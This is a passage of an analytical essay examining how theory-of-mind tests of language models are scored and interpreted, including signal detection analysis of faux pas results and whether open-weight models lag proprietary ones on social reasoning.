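Joint scores can also make progress look sudden. Raising accuracy per story from 90% to 98% would raise the share of tasks solved from 43% to 85%. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that reasoning models' gains are more plausibly due to greater robustness in finding the right answer than to a fundamentally new form of theory of mind. An all-or-nothing rule could easily make that kind of improvement look like a leap.

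### How much 40 tasks can show

With only 40 tasks, a score also depends on which tasks the researcher happened to write. This sampling error is usually estimated by the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. For GPT-4, which solved 75%, it is √(0.75 × 0.25/40), or 6.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points, either way, from roughly 62% to 88%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take almost 290 tasks.

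Kosinski reports a narrower interval, from 66% to 84%. That is about what 80 tasks would give, and the intervals for the other models also fit 80. Kosinski may have counted each task's original and reversed stories separately. That would treat them as independent evidence, even though they share characters and a setting.

One of the study's smaller findings depends on how many tasks of each kind GPT-4 took. It solved 90% of the container tasks and 60% of the moved-object tasks, a difference Kosinski reports as statistically significant. The reported test statistic of 8.07 matches 40 tasks of each kind, but the study describes only 20. With 20, the same test gives 3.33, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 does not have this problem. Even if the two models had taken separate sets of 40 tasks, the confidence interval for the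 difference would run from about 37 to 73 points.

Because the models took the same tasks, a paired comparison can be more precise. It counts only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed. Suppose one model solves 30 of 40 tasks and another solves 24. If the first solved everything the second did and six more, the split is 6 to 0. If neither model were better, a split that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The same totals could also come from 12 tasks that only the first model solved and 6 that only the second solved, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 24% of the time.

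A paired comparison requires the result for every task, which many papers don't print. Gong and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B show why this detail is useful. On Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the model solved 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. If reasoning made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

These calculations don't account for the possibility that the tasks are unusual as a group. A single research assistant wrote Kosinski's 40 false-belief stories, and each follows one of two patterns. The interval applies to more tasks of the same sort, not to conversations or faux pas stories.

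### Five tests and 15 sessions

Strachan and colleagues covered more kinds of social reasoning. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat 70B tests of false belief, irony, faux pas, hinting and strange stories, and ran each test in 15 separate sessions per model. Of the 1,907 human participants, 250 took the main tests, about 50 for each, and the rest took follow-up tests. The table compares each model with people on the stories that earlier researchers had written. P is the probability of observing a difference at least this large if the model and people did not really differ.

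| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people | Near perfect, like people |
| Irony | Better (P = .040) | Worse (P < .001) | Worse (P < .001) |
| Faux pas | Worse (P < .001) | Worse (P < .001) | Better (P = .002) |
| Hinting | Better (P = .040) | No clear difference (P = .626) | Worse (P < .001) |
| Strange stories | Better (P < .001) | No clear difference (P = .110) | Worse (P = .005) |

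The 15 sessions are repeated runs of one model on the same stories, so they measure how much its answers vary and are not equivalent to testing 15 people. A low P value makes it likely that the model would again do better or worse than people on those stories. But there were only ten original faux pas stories, so one badly worded story can affect the score however many sessions are run.

Strachan and colleagues found a problem with the answer key for one of the ten stories. Alice tells Emma that she is sorry about Emma's entry in a competition, before Emma has heard that she lost. Emma asks what she means, and Alice says "Oh nothing". The test question is whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard the results. The answer in the key is "no", but Alice apparently realises it a moment later, and both people and models answered that she did. The researchers accepted those answers, and leaving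 the story out didn't change the overall pattern of results.

Marking the strange stories requires finer judgements. A full explanation earns two points, and one that leaves out the character's state of mind earns one. In one story Simon, who always lies, tells his brother Jim that a missing table-tennis paddle is under the bed, and Jim looks in the cupboard. Strachan and colleagues gave one point to an answer saying that Simon lied, so Jim has to check both places. To earn two points, an answer had to explain that Jim works out where the paddle is because he knows Simon lies.

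*Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* (2024) scored this kind of story differently. It used an Italian version in which a story earns its one point only if the test-taker answers both a comprehension question and a "why" question correctly. The "why" answer can be correct even if it refers to physical events instead of thoughts or feelings, so an explanation worth half marks in one study could earn full marks in the other.

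### Why GPT-4 failed the faux pas test

In one test story, Lisa tells Jill that her new curtains are horrible. GPT-4 identified the remark as potentially hurtful to Jill, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it often answered that the story didn't make this clear. Strachan and colleagues counted any answer other than "no" as wrong. Almost none of the GPT models' mistakes were answers that the speaker did know, which appeared in only two of 349 responses.

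Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. They might produce several explanations but be unable to tell which was more likely. Or they might recognise that the speaker probably didn't know, but avoid committing to an answer that the story doesn't state outright.

To separate these, the researchers changed the question. In one story, James gives Richard a toy aeroplane for his birthday, and Richard later makes a comment suggesting he doesn't appreciate it. The researchers originally asked whether Richard remembered that the aeroplane came from James. In the new version, they asked whether it was more likely that he remembered or that he didn't. With the new wording, GPT-4 got every answer right. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, though it missed the faux pas in about 9% of cases and needed a follow-up question in about 3%.

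This is good evidence that GPT-4 could reach the expected answer and that the original question didn't elicit it. It is weaker evidence about how GPT-4 got there. When Strachan and colleagues sorted the explanations that came with correct answers, the most common kind was circular. One was that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she made the comment without realising that Jill had just bought them. Few explanations went beyond the facts of the story, for instance by considering what the speaker would have done if she had known.

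The researchers also tried marking the original question more leniently, but accepting answers that merely mentioned the speaker's ignorance as a possibility raised GPT-4's score only slightly. They then tried the test's traditional rule, which requires right answers to all four questions about each story. This lowered people's scores, because many answered that the speaker didn't know and so had said nothing wrong. People still scored higher than GPT-4 and lower than Llama 2.

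Whether GPT-4's caution was a mistake is debatable. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer also questioned the expected answer to one story, in which Uncle Tom makes a tactless comment about apple pie. The reviewer thought Tom might have known what kind of pie it was and assumed his hosts knew he disliked it. In the human sample, 78% gave the expected answer to that story, compared with 92% for the story about Jill's curtains. A respondent who says the story leaves the matter open disagrees with most people but may still have understood the characters.

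GPT-4 did much better in another study. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, tested it in November 2023 on the adult version of the faux pas test and found that its accuracy was close to people's. In pilot tests the GPT models had tended to offer several possible answers, so the researchers wrote prompts to discourage this. They also scored correctness separately from the use of words such as "maybe", which appeared in up to 42% of GPT-4's responses, depending on the test and language.

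The two scores measure different things. Holl-Etten and colleagues gave up to six points per faux pas story, one for each of six questions, if the respondent noticed the faux pas. Only one of those questions asks directly what the speaker knew or remembered. A model that always missed that question but got the others right would still score 83%. Their result fits the idea that GPT-4 was withholding answers it could have given, but the stories, the prompt and the scoring had all changed, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference.

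### When the right answer is always "no"

In every story of the original faux pas test, the speaker doesn't know the fact that makes the remark offensive. A respondent who ignores the story and always answers that the speaker didn't know will therefore get a perfect score. The reworded question has the same weakness, because ignorance is always the more likely explanation.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study how people detect faint sounds and images, separates a habit like this from real discrimination. It uses two numbers. The hit rate, H, is how often a respondent reports something when it is there. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often the respondent reports it when it isn't. Here, a hit is answering "didn't know" about a speaker who didn't know, and a false alarm is giving the same answer about a speaker who did. The measure of discrimination is:

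d' = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If a respondent gives the answer equally often in both kinds of story, H equals F and d' is 0, even if the hit rate is high.

Consider three respondents who can all tell the two kinds of speaker apart equally well, with a d' of 2:

| Respondent | "Didn't know" when the speaker didn't know (H) | "Didn't know" when the speaker knew (F) |
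|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 48% | 2% |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% |
| Quick to assume ignorance | 98% | 50% |

The faux pas test contains only the kind of story covered by the middle column, so these equally able respondents would score 48%, 84% and 98% on it. Someone who always answers "didn't know" would outscore them all with 100%, despite having a d' of 0. Adding more stories of the same kind would not fix this, because the test would still not measure F.

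A reviewer raised a similar objection to the first version of the paper, which covered only GPT models. According to Nature Human Behaviour, the reviewer had asked GPT-4 whether someone in the story had said something they shouldn't have, but gave it no story and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes". Another reviewer had asked for an open-weight model so that others could repeat the work. Llama 2's surprising success on faux pas gave the researchers another reason to build a test that a model could not pass by always giving the same answer.

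The new test has six stories, each in three versions. In one story, Michael, who was an awkward teenager and wrote poetry, meets Amanda, a former English classmate, at a school reunion. In the faux pas version, she tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes the boy won't be there. In the neutral version, she asks where the bar is. In the knowledge-implied version, she asks whether he still writes poetry. The question for every version is whether it is more likely that Amanda has recognised Michael as her old classmate or that she hasn't.

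Strachan and colleagues asked each model about each version 15 times, each in a new session, which gave 90 answers per version. They also asked 900 people about one version each. Compared with the neutral version, people shifted towards "didn't know" in the faux pas version and towards "knew" in the knowledge-implied version. Both GPT models made the same two shifts, which a model that always assumed ignorance would not have made. GPT-4 was unsure in 42 of its 90 answers to the neutral version, where the story gives little evidence either way, but in only 6 of 90 for the faux pas version.

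Llama 2 answered "didn't know" more often in the faux pas version than in the neutral one, so it was not just repeating one answer. But it was not detectably more likely to conclude that Amanda recognised Michael when she asked about his poetry (the knowledge-implied version) than when she asked about the bar (the neutral version) (P = .18).

That result is weak evidence of no difference. Strachan and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.56, which means the data are only about 1.8 times as likely if there is no difference as if there is one. The 90 answers also come from just six stories, with 15 answers to each, and answers to the same story are not independent evidence. So the test doesn't prove that the hint had no effect on Llama 2's answers, but it does remove the reason to think the model's near-perfect faux pas score reflected better understanding than people's.

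A second question in the same test gives a clearer picture of bias. The researchers asked whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have. Treating "yes" as correct for the faux pas version and as a false alarm for the other two gives these results:

| Respondent | Hits (%) | False alarms, neutral (%) | False alarms, knowledge implied (%) | d', neutral | d', knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
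| People | 83.6 | 19.3 | 30.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 15.5 | 27.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages come from Strachan and colleagues, and the d' values are calculated from them. Because z(1) is infinite, the calculation for the models uses a standard correction that adds half a response to each count and one to each total. The d' values for models with perfect hit rates are therefore approximate.

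All three models have the same hit rate, so a test with only faux pas stories would have ranked them equal. Llama 2 reported an offensive remark every time, even when Amanda had only asked for the bar, so its perfect hit rate is no evidence that it can tell the versions apart. GPT-3.5 also had a strong habit of answering "yes", but it did so less often when nothing offensive had happened, and its d' is close to people's. GPT-4 separated the versions best on this measure. That doesn't make it better than people at understanding offence, since some people answered "no" to the faux pas version out of unwillingness to blame a speaker who hadn't known the remark would offend.

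The irony test in the main battery already included both ironic and sincere remarks, so its results can separate a habit of answering one way from difficulty telling the two apart. GPT-3.5 made no mistakes on sincere remarks but took some ironic ones at face value, which looks like a bias towards literal readings. Llama 2 made mistakes on both, so its low irony score is better evidence of a real weakness than its high faux pas score is of a strength.

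### How the models took the tests

Strachan and colleagues entered GPT-4's tests by hand on the ChatGPT website in April 2023. The site allowed 25 messages every three hours, so one experimenter ran all of GPT-4's sessions while four others shared GPT-3.5's. They tested Llama 2 with a script in October and November, limiting each answer to 512 new tokens and setting a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens. They also restricted its choice at each step to the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. They report no such settings for GPT-4, and OpenAI chose the ones used on the website.

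When Llama 2 gave an answer that the researchers could not score, such as repeating the question, they generated a new one. On BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues probably counted such answers as wrong, and LLaMA-65B seems to have lost many points that way. Replacing unusable answers makes the score a better measure of what the model can infer but a worse measure of how reliably it answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 rarely gave such answers, so replacing them probably had little effect on its scores. Any effect would have raised them, so unusable answers can't explain why the model did worse than people on irony, hinting and strange stories.

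The researchers were lenient with the GPT models in a different way. On the irony test, these models sometimes began with "yes" and then explained that the speaker did not believe the remark. The researchers, who describe such answers as rare, scored only the explanation. A program that read only the first word, like the one Kosinski used for most answers, would have marked these answers wrong.

Earlier stories and answers also stayed in the model's context throughout each session, so one answer could influence the next. Strachan and colleagues found no effect of a story's position for GPT-4 or Llama 2. GPT-3.5 did better on later irony stories than on earlier ones, even when the order was random, so its irony score partly depends on how many stories each session included.

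Despite these differences, it is fairly secure to conclude that GPT-4 beat Llama 2-Chat 70B on irony, hinting and strange stories. GPT-4 scored higher than people on all three tests and Llama 2 scored lower, and two of the tests required written explanations, which a model could not produce by giving the same answer every time. The hinting result may depend on the marking, however. Holl-Etten and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-4 scored about 67% on hinting, below neurotypical adults, whereas it scored close to 100% here.

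The explanation of GPT-4's faux pas score is a little less secure because the tests behind it were run months apart. The researchers ran the reworded question in April and May 2023, soon after the main test. They ran the three-version test in October and November, when the ChatGPT website may have been using a newer GPT-4. The later results show that GPT-4 was using the speaker's words in the autumn, but only suggest that it did so in April.

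The faux pas test placed Llama 2 above people and people above GPT-4, but this is not a valid ranking of ability. It would be just as misleading if the researchers had tested every model on the same day with identical settings, because in the original stories the speaker never knows the fact that makes the remark hurtful.

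## Whether openness explains the difference: size, training and release date

OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and the proprietary GPT-5 in the same week of August 2025. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 on a capability index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. If GPT-5 also did better on a theory-of-mind test, OpenAI's greater spending on it would be a likelier reason than openness, the explanation given in the argument's fourth premise. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-5 took about 13 times as much computation to train as gpt-oss-120b.

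Publishing a model's weights doesn't change its answers, so the link between openness and test scores must have another cause. One is that companies often keep the weights of their strongest models private so they can sell access. They can decide this after testing a model, so a high score may be why the company withholds the weights.

Companies don't always keep their best models proprietary. Alibaba's proprietary Qwen3-Max has an index of 144.9, slightly below the 145.8 of an open-weight Qwen3-235B model that Alibaba released two months earlier. The premise therefore needs a stricter test of whether proprietary models still do better than open-weight models of similar size, training, release date and general capability.

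### An unmatched comparison

UniToMBench compares five models, including GPT-4o, a leading proprietary model, and Llama 3 8B, the smaller of Meta's two open-weight Llama 3 models. Thiyagarajan and colleagues were testing whether perspective-taking prompts help, so they did not need to match the models. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o got 89.5% of the false-belief questions right and Llama got 60.5%. GPT-4o's simple average over all ten sets of questions is 71.9%, 15 points above Llama's 56.9%.

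The same study included Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google with more than three times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B. Gemma averaged 65.2%, less than 7 points behind GPT-4o, so replacing Llama with Gemma more than halves the apparent gap between proprietary and open-weight models. Gemma tied with GPT-4o on persuasion and beat it by almost 9 points on strange stories.

Using GPT-3.5 as the proprietary model would reverse the result, since Llama 3 8B beat it on all ten sets, but it would be no better as evidence about openness. GPT-3.5 scored 2% on a set where guessing gives 25%, so it probably failed to answer in the required form. It had earlier scored almost 60% on ToMBench, the source of eight of the ten sets.

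On Epoch AI's index, the models paired in other studies are also unevenly matched. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart, differ by about 8 points on the index. This comparison uses Llama 3.1 8B in place of Llama 3 8B, which was released three months earlier.

| Test | Proprietary model | Index | Open-weight model | Index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM, 2023 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.0 | Llama 2 70B | 113.1 | 12.8 |
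| ToMBench, 2024 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 121.8 | Qwen-14B | 112.4 | 9.4 |
| ToMBench, 2024 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 121.8 | Llama 2 13B | 105.3 | 16.5 |
| UniToMBench, 2025 | GPT-4o | 129.3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 115.5 | 13.8 |
| Three story tests, 2025 | GPT-4o | 129.3 | Llama 3.1 405B | 129.1 | 0.2 |
| Three story tests, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 142.6 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.9 | 2.7 |
| CogToM, 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 149.7 | Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | 139.7 | 10.0 |

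The models in the early pairs also differ in training. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 26 times as much computation as training Llama 2 70B and about 130 times as much as training Llama 2 13B. A study that finds GPT-4 ahead of either Llama model has therefore compared it with a model trained using far less computation. Only two of the pairs in the table are close in general capability, and in one of them the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4o on two of the three story tests.

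### How much size matters

Openness cannot explain differences in score among models that are all open-weight. Strachan and colleagues ran all their tests on three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, which share a developer, release date and training method. The table gives the estimated differences in score between sizes, in percentage points.

| Test | 70B ahead of 13B | 13B ahead of 7B |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 29 | 0 |
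| Hinting | 30 | 23 |
| Strange stories | 25 | 6 |
| Faux pas | 5 | 20 |
| Irony | −8 (could be chance) | 25 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B were both near perfect on the false belief test, and GPT-4 had no lead. If the main results had featured Llama 2 13B instead, GPT-4 would have led by roughly 29 points. The faux pas figures need more caution, because the larger models may simply have a stronger bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know.

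Size didn't help on every test. The 13B model beat the 7B model at irony, but the 70B model had no clear advantage over either.

Trott and colleagues studied size across 41 open-weight models from five families. In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks, and Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The passage ends just before the location, with words such as "David thinks the wine is in the". The researchers read off the model's probabilities for the two places and calculated the log-odds:

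log-odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

A positive value means the model favours the original place, which is correct if David missed the move and wrong if he saw it. Each of the 12 stories has 16 versions. They differ in whether David saw the move, which place the story mentions first, which it mentions last, and whether the final sentence states what David thinks or describes him going for the wine. A model that favours the last place mentioned, or always picks the original one, therefore gets about half the answers right.

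In 14 of the 41 models, the log-odds varied more than chance would explain with whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters (95% interval roughly 4 to 12 points). Size, instruction tuning and the amount of training text together accounted for 44% of the variation between models, but only size had a statistically significant effect of its own. The best score, 74.5%, came from versions of OLMo 2 13B, which has less than half as many parameters as the largest model in the main sample.

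### When a larger model is just more biased

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 open-weight models, including newer ones such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Larger models also did better overall in this study, but the improvement came from the false-belief versions, and larger models tended to do worse on the true-belief controls.

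The table gives their results for OLMo 2 as the percentage of correct answers at the end of the main stage of training. Each score is based on 48 passages, and the averages are calculated from the other four columns.

| Model | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "thinks" | False belief, action | True belief, action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 29.2 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 77.1 | 51.6 |
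| OLMo 2 7B | 56.2 | 68.8 | 4.2 | 100 | 57.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 93.8 | 18.8 | 54.2 | 89.6 | 64.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 97.9 | 35.4 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 72.9 |

When the passage ends with what the character "thinks", the 13B model scores 38 points higher than the 7B model on false belief and 50 points lower on true belief. The 13B model names the original place almost every time, whether or not the character saw the move. Both models have a d' (the measure of discrimination used for the faux pas results) of about 0.65, so the 13B model's higher false-belief score comes from a stronger tendency to name the original place. The 32B model has the same tendency, but its d' is about 1.7, so it is better at distinguishing cases where the character saw the move from cases where the character didn't.

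Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" causes the habit. People often write that someone "thinks" something they themselves doubt or know to be false, and a model can learn this association from text. To test this, the researchers measured how the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B Instruct differed between passages with and without "thinks", then added that difference to the model's activity on passages without the word. The model became more likely to name the original place. People show a milder form of the same bias. Trott and colleagues found that the size of the bias in their human participants was close to the middle of the range for their models.

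If a comparison uses only false-belief stories, part of a large proprietary model's lead over a small open-weight one might therefore come from this habit. On true-belief stories alone, the smaller model might even score higher.

The two studies differ on which OLMo 2 model is best. Trott and colleagues put the 13B model ahead of the 32B one, whereas in the averages above it is almost 9 points behind. Their 74.5% for the 13B base model is also 10 points higher than the average in the table. They tested the finished model instead of a version saved earlier in training, and calculated word probabilities slightly differently. Either choice could have contributed to these discrepancies, which is a reason not to read much into small differences on this kind of test.

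Estimates of how much size matters also vary widely. The OLMo 2 averages rise by about 14 points per tenfold increase in parameters, compared with 8 points in the larger sample. Llama 2's false-belief scores did not improve from 7B to 13B, but rose from 13B to 70B at a rate equivalent to about 40 points per tenfold increase.

GPT-4o led Llama 3 8B by 29 points on UniToMBench's false-belief questions. If scores rise 40 points with each tenfold increase in size, a model about five times the size of Llama could have that lead. If they rise only 8 points, the model would have to be about 4,000 times the size, with more than 30 trillion parameters. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, but it is very unlikely to be that large. Size clearly matters, but we can't tell from these studies how much of GPT-4o's lead it explains.

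### Further training

Van Duijn and colleagues' 2023 study, which van Dijk reprints, compared four base models and seven instruction-tuned models with 73 children. Three of the base models had downloadable weights: Falcon 7B, LLaMA 30B and BLOOM (176 billion parameters). The fourth, OpenAI's original GPT-3 (175 billion), was proprietary, which makes the study useful here.

The 37 younger children, aged seven and eight, took first- and second-order Sally-Anne tests and the strange stories. The 36 older children, aged nine and ten, took the Imposing Memory test, which asks whether statements about a story are true. One statement is that Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where to buy stamps. To check that a model wasn't just remembering the Sally-Anne tests and strange stories, the researchers also used versions with new names and objects, and others with an entirely new plot.

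The base models mostly failed, including GPT-3, which is proprietary. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models did best and often beat the children. The study lists one of these, text-davinci-003, at the same size as GPT-3. Because both are proprietary OpenAI models with the same reported size, neither openness nor parameter count can explain the difference in their performance.

Instruction tuning is the obvious explanation for the gap, though OpenAI made other changes between the two models. The test format also differed between the base and tuned models, which could have widened or narrowed the gap.

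Van Duijn and colleagues suggested that instruction tuning helps because it rewards cooperative communication, which requires a model to take account of what the other person knows and wants. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this by comparing base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of open-weight models. Overall, instruction tuning raised accuracy by an amount that would take a model from 50% to about 58%. It helped most on false-belief passages that describe an action instead of a thought, where the base models were weakest.

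Training to reason also raised overall accuracy, so cooperative training can't be the whole explanation, at least for these models. But reasoning training made the models worse on false-belief passages that describe an action, and it lowered their true-belief scores. The researchers looked only at the probability of the next words, so the models had no chance to reason before answering. The results show how the training changed the models' immediate answers, but give little evidence of how well they do after reasoning.

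Trott and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of instruction tuning. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because a study can miss a real effect. Trott's team compared one overall score per model, in which gains on some passages can cancel losses on others. Kouwenhoven's team used more recent models and analysed the answers to individual passages, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

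The finding about training text has a similar problem. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared OLMo 2 models with Pythia models of similar size that had seen about a tenth as much text. The Pythia models stayed at chance at every size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, even though it had seen more text. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, late in the main stage of training.

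Greater size and more training text each seem to help only when a model has enough of the other. The regression by Trott and colleagues estimated a single average effect of text across all model sizes, so it could easily have missed this. But the Pythia and OLMo 2 families also differ in their design and in the quality of their training text, so the amount of text may not fully explain the difference between them.

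### What small models can show about large ones

A fair objection is that most of this evidence comes from small models scored on a single word, while the proprietary models in the comparisons are large chat systems that write out their answers. Trott and colleagues tested no leading proprietary models, but they think it plausible that such models would do better on their passages.

Two checks partly answer the objection. The first used larger models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. All responded to what the character knew, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, no better than OLMo 2 13B. The second prompted the instruction-tuned models with a question in their own chat format, such as where David thinks the wine is. Their average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the best models didn't improve.

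Differences between the stories could explain much of the gap between these low scores and the near-perfect false-belief score of Llama 2 70B in the study by Strachan and colleagues. A model that always names the original hiding place would get full marks in that study, even on the control stories, but only half marks on the 192 passages.

The objection does limit how widely the size estimates apply. The rate of 8 points per tenfold increase in parameters was measured mostly on models too small to do the task, so it may not hold for GPT-4o or Claude. It also can't be used to predict the performance of models that reason for thousands of tokens before answering.

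But the conclusion about openness doesn't depend on that rate. All 41 models are open-weight, and their scores range from near chance to 74.5%. The Llama 2 chat models, which wrote their own answers, also differed by up to 30 points between neighbouring sizes. Gaps this large can arise between open-weight models, so a similar gap between GPT-4o and Llama is weak evidence that openness contributed to it.

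### How far open-weight models lag in general

Release date matters because models of every kind have improved quickly, and open-weight models tend to reach a given level later. Epoch AI estimated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by taking the best open-weight model available that day and finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months. It would average six months if the open-weight model's index score had to be higher than the older leader's.

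The average gap between the best open-weight and proprietary models was 8 index points. The time lag was slightly longer than the three months that a similar analysis found for January 2023 to October 2025.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) also measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures are for two models on one day, whereas the earlier estimate is an average over five months, so they don't show whether the lag has changed.

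The true lag may be longer than either analysis suggests. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. The index also leaves out the leading companies' unreleased models.

Many theory-of-mind comparisons have a lag much longer than three to six months because they don't use the best open-weight model of the time. When Llama 3.1 8B came out in July 2024, GPT-4, which scores well above it on the index, had been out for 16 months. Readers who treat such a model as typical will greatly overestimate how far behind open-weight models are.

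### Whether the theory-of-mind gap is larger than the general one

If open-weight models had a particular weakness in social reasoning, they would do worse on theory-of-mind tests than proprietary models with the same general capability. One rough check is to plot the published test scores of two open-weight models against their capability indices and extend the line through them to predict what a more capable model should score. A proprietary model with an advantage beyond its general capability would score above that line.

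| Test | Open-weight models that set the line | Proprietary model | Predicted score (%) | Actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniToMBench, average of ten sets | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B | GPT-4o mini | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| UniToMBench, average of ten sets | Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B | GPT-4o | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| ToMBench, English | LLaMA2-13B-Chat, Qwen-14B-Chat | GPT-4-0613 | 69.8 | 69.5 |
| ToMBench, Chinese | LLaMA2-13B-Chat, Qwen-14B-Chat | GPT-4-0613 | 83.6 | 73.5 |

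None of the proprietary models scores higher than its line predicts. The first three predictions are within 1.5 points of the actual scores, so general capability alone would account for nearly all of the gap. The Chinese prediction is far too high, probably because Qwen was trained on much more Chinese text than Llama, which makes the line too steep.

The close agreement is partly luck. The line is based on only two models, and each index is uncertain by several points. For example, the 95% interval for Llama 3.1 8B runs from about 105 to 121. At the low end of that interval, the line predicts 68.4% for GPT-4o, leaving it with an unexplained advantage of about 3.5 points. The check therefore can't rule out a small advantage or a small disadvantage for proprietary models.

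Du and colleagues' story tests from 2025 support the same conclusion with more models. Six of the models have an index: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Ranking them by index gives the same order as ranking them by score on ToMi or ExploreToM, except that the last two, whose indices are nearly equal, swap places. DeepSeek-R1 falls between two proprietary models on both tests, as its general capability would predict.

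How closely DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 match depends on which version of R1 Du and colleagues tested. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, six days after Claude Sonnet 4 came out, and its index is only 0.4 points below Claude's. If they tested that version, the two models are very well matched, yet Claude led by 4 points on both ToMi and ExploreToM. With about 300 questions per test, chance could easily produce the ExploreToM lead but would produce the ToMi lead only about 2% of the time. If they tested the January version, its lower index could account for some of the difference.

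CogToM gives the opposite result. Qwen3-235B did at least as well as GPT-5.1 there, although its index is 4 to 10 points lower, depending on the version. The required answer format may have lowered GPT-5.1's score more than Qwen's, so the result doesn't prove that Qwen has unusually good social reasoning.

In the 2026 re-run of FANToM, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within 8 points of GPT-5.5, which was released one day earlier. A rough calculation suggests that the general lag would produce about this gap. GPT-4-0613, with an index of 121.8, scored 26.6% with a chain of thought in 2023, and GPT-5.5, with an index of 158.2, scored 67.4%, so the score rose by about 1.1 points per index point.

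At that rate, the usual gap of 8 index points between the best open-weight and proprietary models would mean a difference of about 9 points on FANToM. The scores from the two years aren't strictly comparable and the 2026 sample was small, so an extra advantage of a few points for either model could have gone unnoticed.

These results give no good reason to think that open-weight models are worse at theory-of-mind tests than their general capability would predict. They also show that a model's capability index is a better guide to its likely result than whether its weights are open.

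### A comparison that could separate the two

A better test would choose pairs of models with similar general capability and nearby release dates, one open-weight and one proprietary. The proprietary model in each pair usually can't be a company's best, because the best open-weight models are months behind. Epoch AI's data offer several suitable pairs from 2026:

| Open-weight model | Index | Released | Proprietary model | Index | Released |
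|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 20 April | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.6 | 17 February |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 27 January | GPT-5.4 mini | 148.7 | 17 March |
| GLM-5 | 146.6 | 11 February | GPT-5.4 nano | 146.2 | 17 March |

The researcher would give both models in a pair the same new stories, with matched true-belief controls and comparable reasoning settings. A regression could then separate the remaining influences:

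score = a + b × capability + c × release date + d × openness + error

Openness is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a proprietary one, so d is the difference between open-weight and proprietary models of equal capability and release date. An estimate near zero with a narrow interval would count against the premise. A clearly negative estimate would mean that open-weight models do worse than expected, but would not show whether the cause was their training data, their developers' priorities or something else.

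The capability scores should come from private benchmarks where possible. If public benchmarks overstate the capability of open-weight models, matching on a public index would pair them with proprietary models that are more capable. The open-weight models would then do worse on new stories, which would look like a weakness in theory of mind. Factual questions about the same stories would help to detect this problem, because a general difference in capability should also lower the open-weight models' scores on those questions.

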